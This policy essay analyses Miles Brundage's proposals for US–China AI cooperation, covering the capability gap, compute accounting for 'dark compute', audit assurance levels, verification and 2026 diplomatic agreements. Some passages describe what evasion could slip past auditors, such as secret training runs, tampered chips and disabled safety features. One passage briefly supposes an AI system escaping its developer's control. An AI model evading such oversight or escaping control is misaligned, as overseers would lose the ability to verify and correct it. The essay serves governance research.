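### How far behind Chinese models are

Brundage's description of the gap changed within six months. In October 2024, he thought it very likely that Western countries would "continue to substantially outcompete China on AI." In April 2025, he and Werner wrote that the gap had "closed substantially in recent years." Both statements could be true, since China could gain ground and still be well behind. But the emphasis is very different, and Brundage and Werner did not mention the earlier forecast. The release of R1 in between may explain the change. Brundage called for cooperation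 both times, so his conclusion evidently does not depend on the gap being small.

In 2026 the gap was a matter of months. Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. They give a rough idea of where China stands, because many of the leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, are Chinese.

Epoch AI, a research organization, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in capability about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. The analysis also found that the gap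 was smallest around the release of R1, so Brundage and Werner were writing soon after China looked strongest.

These figures could understate China's relative position, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. They could also overstate it, because American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Even a ten-month lead is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. To get that much time, the United States would have to slow China further with much more effective controls or persuade it to slow down as well, which is the kind of cooperation Brundage recommends.

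The lead in chips is larger than the lead in models. In May 2026, Anthropic said that democracies had a substantial advantage in computing power and credited export controls with defending it. Diminishing returns partly explain why Chinese models are so close despite this advantage, and distillation may be another reason. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

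It is uncertain how much distillation has helped China. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei took no position on reports that the company had distilled Western models. If distillation explains much of China's progress, chip controls cannot preserve a lead unless American companies also stop others from copying their models. But a country that relies on copying would find it hard to overtake the one it copies. Brundage was unsure in January 2025 how well distillation would work in the long run. He expected companies to adapt, and thought more chips would be an advantage in any case.

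### Whether there is one race to win

The size of the gap also matters in an argument published by the Institute for Law and AI. Based on a comparison with a footrace, the argument is that racing makes sense only for a country far ahead. When two countries are nearly level, each can match the other's extra effort, so both may end up no further ahead and with less safety testing. A country far ahead has a better chance of finishing before its rival can respond. By this reasoning, it is unclear whether the United States should race, because it is well ahead in chips but only months ahead in models.

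The footrace comparison assumes that both countries have the same goal. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published the view that China is pursuing different goals, so there is no single race. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom the editors of the RAND collection cite, count five separate AI races between the two countries. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out that the United States could have the best model for difficult mathematics while China used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons with a cyberattack.

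This weakens the zero-sum view that Brundage criticizes. If China mainly wants AI in its factories, it can succeed without taking anything from an American company trying to build AGI. Amodei could answer that sufficiently general AI would help a country win all of these contests. Bauschard argues that the country would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers before it could use a capable model to produce a fleet of drones. Amodei accepts part of this, since China's industrial base is one reason he fears a world in which the two countries have equally good AI.

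## Shared standards, verification and incentives: his alternative and its prospects

Brundage calls his alternative to a race "competitive coexistence." It combines minimum safety and security standards, verification, and penalties for cheating, and it doesn't require the US and China to want the same things from AI. He had earlier proposed a much more ambitious scheme.

### From one shared project to common rules

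In October 2024 Brundage thought existing proposals for a "CERN for AI" were too vague to judge. Within three months he had written his own, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Under his plan, companies and countries would merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project. They would start by designing chips and data centers secure enough to stop the most capable thieves, who would otherwise take whatever the project invented. Then they would do safety research together and agree on how to proceed, build AI well beyond human level, and share versions of it with the world.

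Members would join gradually so that nobody took a large risk at once. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, another would match it, the first would go up to 3%, and so on. Brundage wanted the United States to lead and thought the project could not put off the question of China's membership for long.

Part of his reasoning is close to Amodei's. A project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety, and a rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. The difference is that many countries would govern the project. But until China joined, it would see an American-led coalition pooling chips and talent to get far ahead, which is what Brundage elsewhere warns against. He admitted that the plan might fail like the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear energy under international control. He hoped AI would be different because private companies, not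 armies, are developing it, and because few firms can make the necessary chips and machines.

In an April 2025 article, Brundage and Werner asked for much less. They wanted Trump and Xi to make an "AI deal" on shared dangers while their countries went on competing. They thought this was politically plausible because Trump liked deals based on shared interests and cared less about shared values. Each country would check that the other kept its promises, probably by tracking its use of computing power. Their model was the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites.

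In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He supported a body that would inspect large data centers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. He thought chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced chipmakers need. But the IAEA's inspections did not prevent the war, even though hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran.

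Brundage also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched more easily than they can find out whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. With AI, they could probably track the ten largest data centers but not the thousand largest, and they might not notice that a company had turned off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate if Iran broke the rules, but Brundage thought some dangerous changes in AI might take hours or even seconds, though he wasn't sure.

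A few days after his post, Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, writes that the strikes dealt a major blow to both international verification and the nuclear program. A year later, according to FDD's *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed — Urgently* (2026), Washington was saying that the inspectors would return, while Iran's foreign ministry denied agreeing to this. Using force against a suspected violator can therefore reduce what others know about its activities.

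### What the standards would cover

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage names three areas where he thinks the United States and China could agree. One is human oversight, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. They made a start in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That promise is a good example of the last mile problem, because an outsider cannot easily see how a government would make decisions about those weapons.

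Another is security against theft, perhaps for the five to ten most capable AI projects. Both countries want to keep these systems away from terrorists and smaller states. Brundage thinks they might even want each other's systems to be secure, just as each would rather the other guarded its nuclear weapons well. This is his least convincing comparison, because stealing a rival's nuclear secrets does little for a country that already has a large arsenal, while a country several months behind in AI could gain a lot by stealing the leading model. Brundage admits that both countries will sometimes have reasons to hack each other. He argues more convincingly from the difficulty of the engineering. Secure chips may need so much open testing that the countries must either develop them together or both remain insecure.

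The remaining standard would keep AI from helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Brundage suggests, for example, that getting such help from a model should cost more than acquiring the same ability another way. Developers of open models would have to assess carefully how much danger each release added. China might find this rule harder to accept than the United States would, because many of the leading open models are Chinese. Brundage concedes that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the treaty banning biological weapons, but he thinks norms against these weapons slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists.

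### Accounting for computing power

To check these standards, inspectors would need to know what a country's largest data centers were doing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes compute accounting, which means tracking a developer's chip use to confirm that it matches what the developer said. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors who know how many chips there are can calculate the most work those chips could have done and subtract the work the developer has explained. Brundage calls the remainder "dark compute."

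For example, a hypothetical data center with 100,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, can do about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). If the declared work accounts for 8.5 × 10^25, then about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, or 18% of the total, are unexplained.

An amount of remaining computing power that is acceptable now can become dangerous as algorithms improve. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by three quarters each year.

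| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the unexplained 18% could achieve, in operations using today's methods | 1.9 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained share that would be only as useful as 18% is today | 18% | 4.5% | 1.1% |

After two years, the unexplained part could do almost three times as much as the whole data center can today. A fixed treaty limit would soon become too loose, so inspectors would have to keep tightening it.

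The calculation also depends heavily on how efficiently the chips run. If they averaged 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, the declared work would account for nearly all of their computing. To tell inefficiency from cheating, inspectors would need detailed records of failures, idle time and how the developer organizes its work, and these are valuable secrets. They would also need to know who was using each data center, since Chinese companies can use chips in other countries.

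### From company audits to treaties

AVERI's work on auditing companies could provide some of the methods. In the January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors have to trust the company.

| Level | What auditors do | What could still escape them | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a system for a few weeks, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
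| 2 | Repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and examine internal records | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Monitor all major training and use of AI continuously | Tampering with chips or monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Add surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and physical tests of chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

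The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. The paper explicitly links the fourth level to arms control and suggests that verifying US–China cooperation may ultimately require it, but describes that level as infeasible at the time. It gives a rough guess of several million dollars a year for audits at either of the top two levels, which is very little compared with the cost of building frontier AI.

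Methods for protecting a company's secrets could also protect a government's. Auditors might work inside the data center on monitored computers, or run tests in a secure system that releases only the result. But each country would need to trust the auditors. According to the paper, the highest level would therefore probably require government involvement, and perhaps security clearances and teams from several countries.

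AVERI cannot provide this by itself. Kahn reported that at launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage expects other organizations to do the audits.

Timing is a serious problem for Brundage's alternative. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), including Brundage, judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of rules for AI in weapons. Five years from publication is mid-2030, two and a half years after the date in Brundage's own AI forecast. If both forecasts are right, the technology he most wants to govern will arrive well before anyone can reliably verify an agreement about it.

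### Whether the penalties fit with reassurance

In the earlier example of two developers, a developer could get 5 by cutting corners while the other tests, compared with 4 if both test, so verification also needs penalties. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability d and the penalty is F, cheating is worth 5 − dF on average, so testing is better only if dF is greater than 1. The penalty has to be larger when verification is weaker. It must be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and more than 10 if they catch a tenth.

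Brundage proposes rewards, such as early access to new AI products, and penalties. Access to advanced chips could depend on following the standards. Stronger measures include tariffs, financial sanctions, trade embargoes and remote switches that turn off chips already sold. In extreme cases, such as AI helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, a coalition of complying states could threaten military action.

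These last measures fit badly with his call to reassure Beijing. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so an off-switch would probably give Washington power over Chinese data centers and Beijing nothing comparable. Brundage would also let countries use the switch against a state that withdrew from the inspection system. China might reasonably conclude that joining would leave it more exposed than staying out.

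Brundage distinguishes a military threat under his scheme from a preemptive attack because the threat would respond to a violation of clearly defined standards. This distinction helps only if both countries accept whoever decides that a violation has occurred. After the strikes on Iran, China's leaders might doubt that inspectors' findings would protect them. China also has nuclear weapons, so an attack on its data centers would risk the kind of war the scheme is supposed to prevent.

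Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that threats and reassurance can work against each other. He thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, and access to chips is that kind of reward. It would reassure China even more if the two governments jointly controlled any off-switch and American data centers faced equal penalties, though Washington would probably resist both. The reward will also lose value as China makes more of its own chips, and Brundage accepts that separate supply chains could give the countries less reason to negotiate.

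### Whether monitoring would reveal too much

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, think ordinary arms control cannot work for AI. They describe a "dead zone" in which civilian and military uses are so similar, and so mixed together, that inspectors cannot check one without learning secrets about the other. Inspecting an AI model might reveal its algorithms, training data and how the military plans to use it, whereas a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's aircraft or tanks. They therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for the large general-purpose models that companies now build.

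Their alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Members might have to put a cryptographic mark in every military system or run it on distinctive hardware, and other countries would have to follow the same rules to buy the cartel's military technology. But a mark would identify only the military systems that carry it, so someone would still have to inspect an unmarked system to show that it was civilian.

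Brundage agrees that outsiders probably can't tell from visible signs alone whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. His standards avoid some of this difficulty. Rules on theft and human oversight could apply to any very capable system, whoever uses it, so inspectors wouldn't need to sort civilian systems from military ones. But they would still need access to data centers that do military work, which would risk exposing secrets.

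Improving the technology may not remove that risk. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI that helps inspectors catch a hidden training run also helps them work out other secrets from the data they collect. Records of chip failures might show how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis, and an adversary could store the records until it had better tools to analyze them. The inspected country would respond by providing less data, which would leave its rival less certain and therefore more likely to demand intrusive inspections.

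Daley points out that technical evidence cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think verification could succeed even though they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Countries would install simple, specialized hardware in their data centers to record what the chips did. Both sides would inspect a separate data center, which could then check those records and reveal only whether a rule had been broken. Daley also wants to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, but calls it conjecture that this could withstand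 a hostile state. Settling the disagreement would require building such systems and trying to break them.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They treat these approaches as complementary, much as Brundage combines audits, cryptographic records and the tracking of chips. They caution that some methods are less mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper shows that experts from both countries can discuss the problem in detail, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

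Even excellent monitoring would not give the two countries a reason to agree. Daley assumes that both want to avoid being surprised by the other's progress. If the leader thinks its advantage could become permanent, it has little reason to warn its rival. Brundage and Amodei disagree on this same point, which inspection technology cannot resolve.

### What the governments agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They had agreed only to talk, so there was nothing to verify. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described the dialogue as a chance to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. Semafor reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to keep AI models away from "nonstate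 actors." Keeping models from such actors is also one of Brundage's aims. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had listed the dialogue as a formal result of the summit while Washington had issued no parallel statement.

Some American experts wanted the talks to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended exchanging technical practices without negotiating an arms-control agreement or discussing export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel," in which each country would improve its own safety work by sharing selected information about threats and testing. These proposals need much less trust than Brundage's, but they would not reassure a government that feared its rival was secretly cutting corners on safety.

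On July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The July 28 appeal matters because it came from people whose companies would have to slow down, and because they asked for the kind of research Brundage says is missing. But it was addressed only to the US government, and it didn't bind the companies or China.

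Xi came to Washington in September, and the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold their next exchange on the technology's risks and benefits by November, according to the official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

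The incident channel is the year's most concrete result. Brundage had pointed out that governments created nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and this time they acted before a comparable disaster. A channel could help if an AI system escaped its developer's control or a cyberattack appeared to come from the other government. But the announced wording does not define an incident or require either country to report one. Each government can check whether the other answers a call, but not whether it has kept an accident secret. A call between officials might also be too slow to stop a flash war.

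The September agreement supports Brundage and Werner's judgment that Trump might make a deal with China on AI, although that doesn't mean their article influenced either government. It is much smaller than the deal they wanted, since it sets no safety standard, gives inspectors no access and includes no penalties.

Brundage's chapter includes some smaller steps that could come next, such as US and Chinese visits to each other's research laboratories and advance notice of major new models. Notice would be easy to check for public models, because everyone can see when a company releases one. Checking would be much harder for models that a company or an army used only internally, and inspectors would need access that neither government has yet offered.
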